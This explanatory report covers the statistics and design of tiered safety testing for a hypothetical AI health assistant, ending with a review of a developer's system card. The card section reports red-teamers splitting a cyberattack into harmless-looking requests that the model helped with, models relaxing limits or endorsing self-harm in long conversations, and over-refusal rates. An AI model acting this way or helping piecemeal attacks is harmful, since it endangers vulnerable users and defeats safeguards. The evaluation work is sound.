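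Part of the reserve can go to repeating tests the assistant has already passed. A model may answer the same question well three times and badly the fourth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the first few results, and similarities between prompts, to choose which prompts to run again. If the assistant mishandles one question about herbal remedies and blood thinners, for example, similar questions that it passed once are worth repeating. Because this method favors prompts that seem likely to fail, the share of repeated tests that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

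### When another test is worth running

Another test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. The *value of information* from a batch of tests is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. If this value is less than the cost of the tests, the money should go elsewhere.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes the assistant fail in 1% of urgent conversations. Without the fault, or once the team fixes it, the rate is 0.05%. The fault would cause 4.75 extra serious harms a month. If it exists, 300 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so running them prevents 0.1 × 0.95 × 4.75, or about 0.45, serious harms a month on average. Planning a second batch of 300 prevents only another 0.02, because the first batch would probably have found the fault. The same 300 tests on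 billing would prevent no serious harm, though they might improve the service.

The example is too simple to replace the gate, because it includes only two possible failure rates. An assistant that fails 0.2% of the time exceeds the limit but has about a 30% chance of passing all 600 tests.

The team can also stop testing a version when further results can't change the decision. Under a rule that allows no failures, if the assistant fails its 40th test on urgent symptoms, the other 2,955 can't make that version pass. The team may want to run some of them anyway to find more faults before the next repair, but it should save most of them for the repaired version. It also makes sense to begin with a small batch in every subdomain. If the team finishes all the tests on urgent symptoms and then finds a fault in medication, it will have to repeat the urgent-symptom tests after repairing the shared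 model.

More precise estimates don't always lead to better decisions. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating the scores of 19 question-answering systems from a limited number of human grades. Some methods estimated individual scores more accurately but were worse at picking the best system, which depends on the differences between scores.

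### Adjusting the plan as results arrive

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet. If the rate for suicide and self-harm were 2% instead of 0.1%, that subdomain should get about 2,430 of the 6,706 tests rather than 763. The obvious remedy is *two-step allocation*, in which the evaluator runs a small pilot in each subdomain to estimate the failure rates, then uses those estimates to divide the remaining tests.

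Using a small pilot to divide the budget can go badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the pilot has 50 tests in each subdomain that can cause serious harm. At the expected rates, there is a 45% chance that wellness has at least one failure and the other three have none. An evaluator who took these results at face value would estimate zero variance in the other three and spend the entire remaining budget on wellness. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows the same weakness in experiments that compare treatments, where a small pilot can make the final estimate less precise than an even split would, particularly if the groups are about equally variable or extreme results are unusually common. The second condition applies to tests that almost always pass.

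Better methods account for the chance that a subdomain with no failures in the pilot will fail later. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, run every task in a benchmark a few times and analyze all the results in one statistical model, so a task with no failures still counts as somewhat uncertain. They tested this on 107 combinations of models and benchmarks, with average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task. Compared with running each task equally often, the method reduced the variance of the overall score by an average of 12.8% at the smallest budget and 33.6% at the largest. Perfect knowledge of the tasks would have reduced it by about 60%.

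Only one combination did worse than equal allocation, by at most 2.4%. In that case, the model passed or failed most tasks almost every time, so a short pilot couldn't show which tasks were more variable. Medical safety tests are similar, since models pass nearly all of them.

TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues proposed in June 2026, updates the plan after every test. The letters stand for Thompson sampling, a way of making choices under uncertainty by acting on randomly drawn guesses. It works as follows:

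1. Run at least two tests in each group.
2. For each group, randomly draw a plausible value for the variance of its results. The draws range widely when the group has had few tests and narrow as results accumulate.
3. Calculate how much one more test would improve the estimate if that value were right. This is size² × variance ÷ (n(n + 1)), where n is the number of tests so far. If costs differ, divide by the cost of a test.
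4. Run one test in the group with the largest improvement, update its range, and return to step 2.

To apply this to the health assistant, an evaluator would use W in place of a group's size. Because the variances are drawn at random, a subdomain that passes its first several tests will still occasionally get a variance high enough to be tested again. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares converge to the Neyman allocation when the number of groups is fixed.

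They tested the method on simulated errors in five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%, and on a real classifier of online comments. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the error Neyman allocation would achieve if the variances were known, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 tests.

| Method | Simulated errors | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
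| Two-step, taking the pilot at face value | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Test by test, taking results at face value | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

Equal shares did far better than either method that took early results at face value, so an evaluator who lacks the statistical expertise for TS-Neyman loses fairly little by dividing the budget equally. The lowest error rate in these tests was about 2%, twenty times the assistant's top-tier limit, so TS-Neyman may not work as well for much rarer failures.

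With TS-Neyman, evaluators also have to wait for each grade before choosing the next test, which is impractical if doctors grade in weekly batches. Shen and colleagues adapted TS-Neyman to their own benchmarks and found that their two-step method, which requires waiting for results only once, was slightly more precise at every budget.

A gate needs a fixed number of tests, so these adaptive methods should divide only the rest of the budget. If failures lead to more tests at the gate and the evaluator then judges the enlarged sample by the usual formula, the 95% confidence no longer holds, just as when someone extends a run after seeing a failure.

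### Combining human and automatic grading

Human grading often costs more than running the test, so evaluators can also save money by having an AI grade most answers and people grade a few. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sets of grades. Suppose an AI marks 4% of 10,000 wellness answers as failures. Clinicians grade a random 500 of these answers and find a failure rate one percentage point higher than the AI did on the same 500. The combined estimate is 5%, the AI's 4% plus the one-point difference. The clinicians' grades correct the AI's bias, and the large number of AI grades makes the estimate more precise.

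Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, correct for the AI grader's errors separately in each group of answers, since a grader may be too strict on one kind of answer and too lenient on another. Their method also adjusts the weight given to the AI's grades in each group. It divides the human grades using a modified Neyman allocation, which gives more of them to groups where the gap between human and AI grades varies more. In a test on whether AI-written summaries were faithful to their sources, 300 human grades gave about as precise an estimate as 600 would have without the AI grader. But the confidence intervals rely on large samples and can be wrong when a group has only a handful of human grades.

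The savings shrink as failures become rarer. Suppose an AI grader catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and costs a hundredth as much per grade as a person. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives how often to pay for a human grade as well. At a wellness failure rate of 2%, its formula has people grade about 15% of answers, which gives the same precision as human grading alone for about 20% less money. At the top-tier rate of 0.1%, it has people grade every answer. False alarms then outnumber real failures by about ten to one, and the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the basic correction would make the estimate about ten times as variable as using the human grades alone. Giving the AI grades less weight avoids this increase, but even unlimited free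 AI grades would then reduce the variance by only about 6%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that AI grading helps most when the true rate is near 50%. Most published savings come from that easier range. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed about 40% of the usual budget in one comparison of two chatbots, but the "expensive" grader in that comparison was itself an AI model.

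An AI grader can still sort top-tier answers, but experts have to read the flagged ones and a large random sample of the rest. If they read 500 unflagged answers and find no failures, the failure rate among such answers could still be 0.6%. To show that the rate is much lower, they have to read thousands or trust an earlier measurement of how many failures the grader misses.

Later work suggests that most of the benefit comes from sorting. Liu, Zou and colleagues divided answers into ten bins by their AI score, had people grade the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human grades, weighting each bin by its size. Adding the best simple correction based on the AI's scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Grading a larger proportion of some bins than others sometimes helped, but it made the estimates worse when the AI was confident about answers on which human grades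 varied. Using a pilot to set the proportions improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Intervals that are too narrow are worse for a release decision than a slightly less precise estimate.

Other researchers get the cheap information from different sources. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide a budget among several AI graders with different prices, relying on the cheapest when money is short and adding better ones as the budget grows. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a smaller model each question ten times and use the disagreement among its answers to guess where the larger model's results will vary. This saved an average of 22.9% of the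 grading budget on benchmarks with definite right answers, but the method would miss a dangerous mistake that the small model makes consistently.

For very rare failures, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) modifies the model instead of the grader, much as Angell and colleagues did, and requires grading only one batch of 1,024 outputs. Its estimates mostly matched direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000, while grading the same number of ordinary outputs usually found no failures. The estimates were far off when the modified model failed in different ways from the original.

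Evaluators can also borrow information from other subdomains. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) pulls each group's estimate toward a value predicted from the other groups, more strongly when the group has few grades. This made estimates more accurate overall on a benchmark and on real conversations, but it is risky for a gate because it can understate a subdomain's failure rate. If the measured failure rate is 2% for suicide and self-harm and the other subdomains suggest 0.4%, giving the subdomain's own data a weight of one quarter would lower the estimate to 0.8%. A safer option is to share only information about the grader's errors, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) does, so that each subdomain keeps its own correction and confidence interval.

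All these ways of combining grades require people to grade a random sample, or one where the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection. Companies often instead review the conversations that users complained about. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with real chatbot ratings by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. The estimates were biased. Adding an AI grader didn't remove the bias, and collecting more ratings only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value.

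## Choosing the kinds of test for each tier

Running more tests where the stakes are higher doesn't help if the failures never show up in that kind of test. Suppose 20% of the invented assistant's conversations about urgent symptoms run to more than five messages, and the assistant fails in 2% of these because it loses track of an early symptom, but never fails in shorter ones. Its true failure rate is 0.4%, four times the limit, which means about 2 serious harms a month. If every test is a single question, the assistant will pass all 2,995 of them. It would also pass 30,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate would then be 0.01%, one-fortieth of the true rate.

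### From cheap tests to expensive ones

The quickest kind of test sends the assistant one question and has software grade the answer. A team can run thousands overnight and repeat them after every change, so these tests are good at finding frequent mistakes and ones that a recent update introduced. According to Singapore AISI, fixed rules work well for objective criteria such as opening hours, but less well when someone has to interpret the answer. An AI judge can handle free text but may share the biases of the system it is grading. With either grader, a single-question test can't reveal a failure that depends on what the user says next.

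Simulated long conversations can show whether an assistant forgets details, asks too few questions, or gradually changes the kind of advice it gives. A second AI model plays the user from a written description, such as a father who mentions his daughter's stiff neck only if asked. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the US regulator is concerned about chatbots that become more directive as a conversation goes on. For example, an assistant might start with general facts about migraine and end by telling the user not to go to a hospital. The weakness of these tests is that the simulated user may be more patient and articulate than someone in pain.

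For expert-graded cases, clinicians read the answers and judge them against the written standard. At five minutes each, grading 2,995 conversations would take about 250 hours. Clinicians can catch omissions and errors of judgment that automatic graders accept. But they read the whole answer calmly, while a frightened user may stop after the first sentence. Clinicians also see only the cases somebody thought to include.

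In adversarial testing, people look for conversations that make the assistant fail. Some pose as users with bad intentions. Others try innocent but unusual descriptions, such as a heart attack that the patient insists is indigestion. This is the best way to find failures nobody anticipated. Each failure should lead to a fix and new tests, but none of these conversations should count toward the 2,995, because they aren't typical of real use.

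Trials with users show what people do after reading an answer. The participants may be patients, volunteers acting out a written case, or trained actors (standardized patients). Suppose the assistant's answers about urgent symptoms meet the written standard, but 5% of users misread them and stay at home. Graders who see only the answers would record no failures. In a trial with 300 people, about 15 would make this mistake, so the evaluator would almost certainly notice it. But the same trial is far too small to show that the assistant is safe enough for the top tier, because even 300 conversations without a failure can't put the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. Volunteers also know they aren't ill, so they may read more carefully than someone who is short of breath.

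In supervised use, the assistant works on live conversations while people control what users see. This can begin with a *shadow deployment*, in which nurses answer users and the assistant drafts answers that users don't see. If nurses were already handling the example's traffic, 2,995 conversations about urgent symptoms would arrive in about four days, and the same number about suicide and self-harm in about 18 days. But users respond to the nurse's answers, so the evaluator can't see how the conversation would have continued from the assistant's.

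Clinicians can then start approving the assistant's drafts and sending them to users. The evaluator should record every draft that a clinician corrects, or the results will measure the assistant and the clinician together. Other clinicians should also check a sample of the approved drafts, because a clinician who has just approved 500 good answers may not read the next one closely.

The FDA is considering several of these methods for medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that manufacturers would combine reusable benchmark tests with clinical confirmation, because benchmarks may miss problems related to users, patient populations or how clinics work. Confirmation could involve past patient inputs, shadow deployment, standardized patients, grading by clinicians or prospective studies. Lenz expects setting sample sizes to be the hard part,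 and the FDA has asked for advice on it.

### Influence and consequence

Engineers who simulate medical devices also have to decide what evidence is enough. A manufacturer might want to use a computer model to help show that a metal implant won't crack. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a mechanical engineering standard usually called V&V 40, ties the evidence for such a model to how much a decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe the steps, which look like this for the implant:

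1. State the question, such as whether the implant will resist cracking under the worst expected load.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence there will be.
3. Rate the *model risk*, which combines *model influence* (how much weight the model has relative to other evidence) with *decision consequence* (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be).
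4. Set goals for the evidence that match the model risk.
5. Check the model's code, calculations and predictions, and judge whether the checks are close enough to the intended use.

The standard has 23 factors for judging evidence, and the user picks a level of rigor for each one based on the model risk, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. For one factor, the levels run from a single test sample to a large, statistically relevant number, according to FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on the agency's guidance. Sample size is only a small part of the scheme, which also covers how closely the checks resemble the real use. For example, engineers may check a model of bone around a hip implant against a synthetic bone in a laboratory, although the model has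 to work for patients with many different skeletons. Testing 100 more synthetic bones would not show whether the model works for those patients.

The FDA has based two guidance documents on this standard. The device guidance, final since November 2023, covers physics-based models but excludes standalone machine learning. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) extends the idea to AI that produces evidence about drugs. It was still a draft in August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

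The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In a drug trial, an AI model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In a factory, an AI system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The consequence is also high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the model risk medium. The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but leaves the figures to be set case by case.

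The FDA has so far published only a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments on it closed in October 2026. The paper replaces model influence with the software's activity, on a scale from giving information to acting without supervision. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much testing each combination of activity and consequence would need.

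For the health assistant, model influence corresponds roughly to two parts of the chance of harm: whether the user acts on an answer, and whether anyone corrects it in time. Someone with chest pain may have only the assistant's answer to rely on, so urgent symptoms rate high on both influence and consequence, as do suicide and self-harm. A wrong dose can also be very serious, but a pharmacist may catch it, so medication rates in the middle, like the vials. These ratings match the example's existing tiers.

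Evaluators can also apply the standard to the tests themselves, since a simulated user is a model whose output informs a decision. If simulated conversations are the main evidence for releasing the system to handle urgent symptoms, the evaluator needs to compare simulated users closely with real ones, for example on how often each group leaves out an important symptom. A lighter comparison is enough if the simulations only supplement a shadow deployment.

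### Aviation's software levels

Aviation requires more assurance tasks for software whose failure would be more serious. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, has five levels that match the FAA's classes of failure, from catastrophic (level A) to no safety effect (level E). Each level has a list of objectives, for example that the software's requirements satisfy those of the aircraft system it belongs to. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Under the European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so excellent testing can't make up for a missing review.

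Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but by Rapita's figures it requires independence for 25 more objectives than level C does. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* defines independence as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

Independence matters because developers tend to overlook the same things in testing that they overlooked in training. If the health assistant's developers never consider that someone might describe an asthma attack as "can't get a full breath", they probably won't train for it or test for it. A colleague on another team might think of it. In the top tier, even a colleague may not be independent enough, because they may want the product to launch on time. An outside organization is under less of that pressure, and can keep its questions secret so that developers can't train the assistant on them. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering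 whether independent third parties could maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or supply expert graders.

### Tests for the health assistant

Taking graded rigor from V&V 40 and added independence from aviation, the company might set these requirements.

| Tier | Kinds of test | Graders | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | Automatic single questions | Software that checks answers against records | None required |
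| General wellness | Automatic single questions and some simulated long conversations | An AI judge, with clinicians grading a random sample | Someone who did not set up the AI judge checks its accuracy |
| Medication questions | The same, plus expert-graded cases and adversarial testing | Pharmacists, who read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest | People outside the product team write and grade the tests |
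| Urgent symptoms; suicide and self-harm | All six kinds | Emergency doctors or mental health clinicians, two for each flagged answer | An outside organization holds the tests and reports to someone not responsible for the launch |

The number of tests for each gate stays the same, but the tests should have the same mix of lengths as real conversations. In the example at the start of this section, about 600 of the 2,995 tests on urgent symptoms would have more than five messages. If 2% of those failed, there would be about 12 failures, and the assistant would have almost no chance of passing.

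The top tier's tests need changes for suicide and self-harm. The company can't reasonably ask people in a suicidal crisis to try an unproven assistant, so trained actors should take their place in the user trials. A clinician should also approve every answer during supervised use.

### Whether careful work can replace a measured rate

Airlines fly with software that nobody has tested long enough to show that it meets the strictest limits. Butler and Finelli calculated that such tests would take far too long. Developers instead follow a demanding process, which regulators accept as evidence. Holloway writes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that the previous edition of the standard had been the main route to approval for about two decades.

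A good process can find faults that tests would almost never trigger. If a program divides by the airplane's altitude, a reviewer can see that it will fail when the altitude is exactly zero, while millions of random tests might never use that value. The process also leaves records, which an outsider can inspect more easily than a developer's general assurance that the software is good.

Little evidence links a given amount of process to a given failure rate. Rapita's summary lists a rate of 1 in 1 billion per hour beside level A, but satisfying 71 objectives doesn't measure that rate. Experience in service can't confirm it either. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year, ten years without a failure would show that the rate is below about 1 in 10 million per hour, the figure for level B. Showing 1 in 1 billion would take the same fleet 1,000 years. Comparing software at different levels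 is no easier, because the more dangerous systems may also have more backups.

In *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, Szabó similarly complains that ASME's standards require evidence that engineers did appropriate checks, but that compliance doesn't show whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. This is a little harsh on V&V 40, since the checks that Viceconti and colleagues describe include how closely a model's results match experiments. But Szabó has a point, because the standard lets its users decide how close the match must be.

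Another approach is a *safety case*, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* contrasts this with following a standard that specifies the processes, reviews and documents. Holloway's paper works toward a similar argument for DO-178C, a standard that leaves its reasoning mostly implicit. Writing the argument down lets a critic attack a particular step, but the claim that good practice leads to a low failure rate still needs support.

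That step is even harder to support for a language model. Reviewers of aircraft software can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out, but nobody can do this for an assistant's advice to call an ambulance, because the model learned that behavior in training and no engineer specified it. Two updates developed similarly can also behave differently, as the jump in extremist content in Williams and colleagues' data suggests.

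The FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI, as Digital Health Insights reports. The agency is considering an approach closer to how doctors are assessed, with tests of competence, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Exams are useful for assessing doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about drugs can usually also spot a dangerous prescription. Models are less consistent, as the gap between textbook knowledge and medication safety in the SafeMed-R1 comparison showed. Lenz raises the more basic problem that the FDA doesn't discuss how manufacturers should derive criteria for an acceptable answer when answers vary so much.

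Evaluators should therefore measure a failure rate when they can, and a rate of 0.1% can be measured. Process still matters because a careless evaluator can ruin the measurement, for instance by loosening the written standard after seeing the answers or testing a different version from the one the company releases. For failures too rare to measure, the only evidence is often about process, and this evidence is weak for a language model. The company may then have to change what the assistant does. Slides on V&V 40 published by IMAG, a group of US agencies that fund biomedical modeling, recommend redefining the context of use when a plan for gathering evidence isn't achievable, since this changes the risk and the evidence required. For example, the health assistant could explain the insulin dose a doctor has prescribed and leave any changes to a nurse.

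## How AI developers test by subject today

The company behind the hypothetical health assistant would probably build it on a large model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The first safety evidence available to the company would be the developer's *system card*, a report on how the developer tested the model before release. Developers already break down many of the test results in these reports by subject.

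Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has separate results for child safety, mental health, weapons and cyberattacks, among other subjects. Its healthcare benchmarks are in the capabilities chapter, so a model that gets insulin doses wrong would probably lose points there and not in the safety tests. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

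Anthropic ran most of its tests of harmful requests on two versions of the product. One was the model without added instructions, accessed through the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build their own products. The other was the consumer app, where a *system prompt* gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Neither version included the safeguards that run alongside the model in real use, such as automatic monitoring.

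### Single questions in 16 policy areas

The broadest test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model receives one harmful request at a time, and its *harmless response rate* is the share of responses that don't help with the harm. The test also includes questions in the same areas that the model should answer, and counts how often it refuses them.

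Three subjects also have their own results. The table shows the share of acceptable responses for Fable 5.1.

| Subject | Single questions, API | Single questions, app | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 areas | 94.67% ± 0.73% | 99.53% ± 0.08% | no overall score | no overall score |
| Child safety | 99.90% ± 0.15% | 99.98% ± 0.05% | 84% ± 6% | 100% |
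| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% ± 0.34% | 100% | 60% ± 14% | 94% ± 7% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% ± 0.96% | 99.43% ± 0.36% | expert review only | expert review only |

The system prompt raised the model's harmless rate from 94.67% to 99.53%, but it also raised refusals of acceptable questions from 0% to 0.34%. Reporting both kinds of error for the same areas shows this tradeoff, which is why the example has a separate limit on excess caution.

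On the API, Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points lower overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Most of the gap came from illegal substances. In one test, the model refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly to reveal more kinds of failure, and it failed many such answers even though they discouraged drug use. An addiction doctor might have passed some of them. The 5.33% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would hurt someone.

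The harmless rate can also be too high, because a bare refusal counts as harmless under the general definition even if it leaves out something the user needed to hear.

### Long conversations with a simulated user

Anthropic also tests whether the model stays safe over a whole conversation in selected areas, including suicide and self-harm, child safety, biological weapons, violent extremism, surveillance, and influence operations. Its policy experts specify a simulated user's aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The influence operations test, which was new in this card, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

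On the API, Fable 5.1 passed 99.30% of single questions about suicide and self-harm but only 60% of long conversations. Tests of long conversations matter because an evaluator who saw only the single questions would think the model handled the subject almost perfectly. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two tests use different standards and the simulated user may push harder than the people who wrote the single questions.

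Anthropic's reviewers also describe failures that a single-question test can't reveal. In several subjects, the model sometimes helped before finding out what the user intended, or set a limit and then relaxed it later in the conversation. A user in a crisis may talk to a health assistant for an hour, so the invented company should test for both failures.

Each area has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. A score of 60% for suicide and 84% for child safety doesn't show that the model handles suicide worse. Evaluators also can't put these scores into the formula for total harm, or use them to decide which subject should get the next thousand tests, because a failure in one area may be much milder than a failure in another. A gate avoids this problem because it compares each subject's score only with that subject's limit.

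Comparisons over time also need care. Under the new rules for influence operations, a model fails if it gives part of the help, even if it doesn't finish the task. So a model could score lower than its predecessor did a year earlier without behaving any worse.

### Sixty percent, give or take fourteen

The scores for long conversations about suicide and self-harm have the widest margins in the table. Anthropic doesn't define the "±" in these sections. If it marks a 95% confidence interval, 60% ± 14% is about as precise as a score from 47 independent conversations, and the overall single-question score is about as precise as one from 3,600. If it marks one standard error, the first number drops from 47 to about 12.

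The actual number of conversations may be larger, because several may share a scenario. But conversations that share a scenario provide less evidence than independent ones. If their correlation were 0.3, the 160 conversations about influence operations would provide only as much evidence as about 43 independent ones. Whatever the count, the suicide score rests on less evidence than the invented company needs for appointments and billing, where it runs 59 tests and accepts no failures.

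Margins this wide make it hard to compare models. Fable 5.1 scored 60% on the API and Claude Mythos 5 scored 54%, but the margin on the difference is about 20 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 scored 58%, and the four-point gap between it and Mythos 5 may be due entirely to chance. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with differences in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

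This is precise enough for some decisions. Even at the top of its range, 74%, the API version would mishandle about a quarter of these conversations, so a developer can tell that it needs more protection without testing another thousand. The 34-point gap between the API and the app is also much too large to be chance, so the system prompt clearly helps.

Precision matters more for the app, because ordinary users use that version. A score of 94% ± 7% could mean that about one in eight hard conversations goes wrong or that almost none do. The new model might be worse than Fable 5, which had scored 100% in the app, but the difference could also be chance. If each model had about 50 conversations, the new model failed three and Fable 5 failed none. If three failures were distributed at random among those 100 conversations, all three would be the new model's about one time in eight.

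The 100% figure has no margin of error beside it, which makes it look more certain than the others. With about 47 independent conversations and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 6%.

The example's calculation of serious harm can't use any of these percentages directly, because the simulated users are designed to put the model under pressure. The invented company also can't assume the 94% applies to its product, because it would build on the API and write its own system prompt. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, but each company has to test whether its safeguards are as effective.

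Anthropic says it runs its suicide tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That makes sense for improving a model, but for a release decision, the evaluator needs to test the version that users will get. Even the app results come from a near-final system prompt, which may differ from the final one.

### What the expert readers found

Anthropic's internal policy experts read the conversations as well as the scores. On suicide and self-harm, they found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. It also didn't promise that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. But it sometimes treated self-harm as an effective coping strategy, and sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. The responses containing these remarks always discouraged self-harm and pointed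 users to human support.

Developers can use this description, unlike a score, to identify what to repair. Before the launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the app's system prompt not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does so first. It reports that this partly solved the problem.

Disordered eating has no score for long conversations, and testing depends on the same experts reading them. The experts noticed that when users described eating very little, the model still tended to calculate calorie figures, usually to persuade them to eat more. It takes a specialist to see that users can treat a well-meant number as a target. When testing relies on expert reading, outsiders cannot tell how often the behavior occurred or whether it became rarer in the next model.

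These readers were the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger role for outside mental health experts. Outside experts can bring knowledge a company lacks, but they aren't fully independent if the company chooses them and decides what to publish.

### The separate work on weapons and cyberattack

Developers put much more effort into subjects where misuse could cause a catastrophe. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic first tests what the model can do without the relevant safeguards, using automatic tests and exercises with people. It compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose skills currently limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some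 uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The November tests of Mythos 5.2 show how such a judgment works. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was wrong about which ideas were new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what result would have crossed the threshold. CB-2 is defined in words, and readers can't tell from the definition what feasibility score would meet it.

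On cyberattack, Anthropic also separates ability from safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test setup lacked some of the browser's defenses. Anthropic then tested whether Fable 5.1's safeguards could keep such abilities out of reach. It also hired outside testers to try to break them:

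- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It extracted useful information on two, both from the second half.

Trajectory Labs also found a weakness that testing requests separately would miss. In ten sessions, the testers broke an attack into small pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with them. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects such weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1.

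This matches testing to the stakes, with more tests, more kinds of test and more independence where a failure could be worst. But it ranks subjects by the largest harm a single misuse could cause, so it places a subject like suicide lower, even though each failure can kill one person and the failures add up over millions of users. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many conversations, so about 1,000 independent ones would cut the margin from 14 points to 3. At ten user messages each, that is 10,000 requests to the model, fewer than Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent in total. Writing enough different scenarios and checking the grades would cost more than the requests, but a developer of this size could probably afford it.

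### Four categories within cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is also an example of setting tiers within a single subject. People use the same skills to protect computers and to attack them, so blocking the whole subject would hurt defenders. Anthropic therefore divided cybersecurity into four categories for Fable 5. The model's *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, are trained to tell these categories apart.

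| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, developing working attacks | Block until better controls can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
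| Benign use | Writing secure code, repairing known flaws, studying logs | Allow |

Prohibited uses are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. In the high-risk category, a legitimate request and a criminal one can be worded identically, and the difference is who is asking and whether they have permission.

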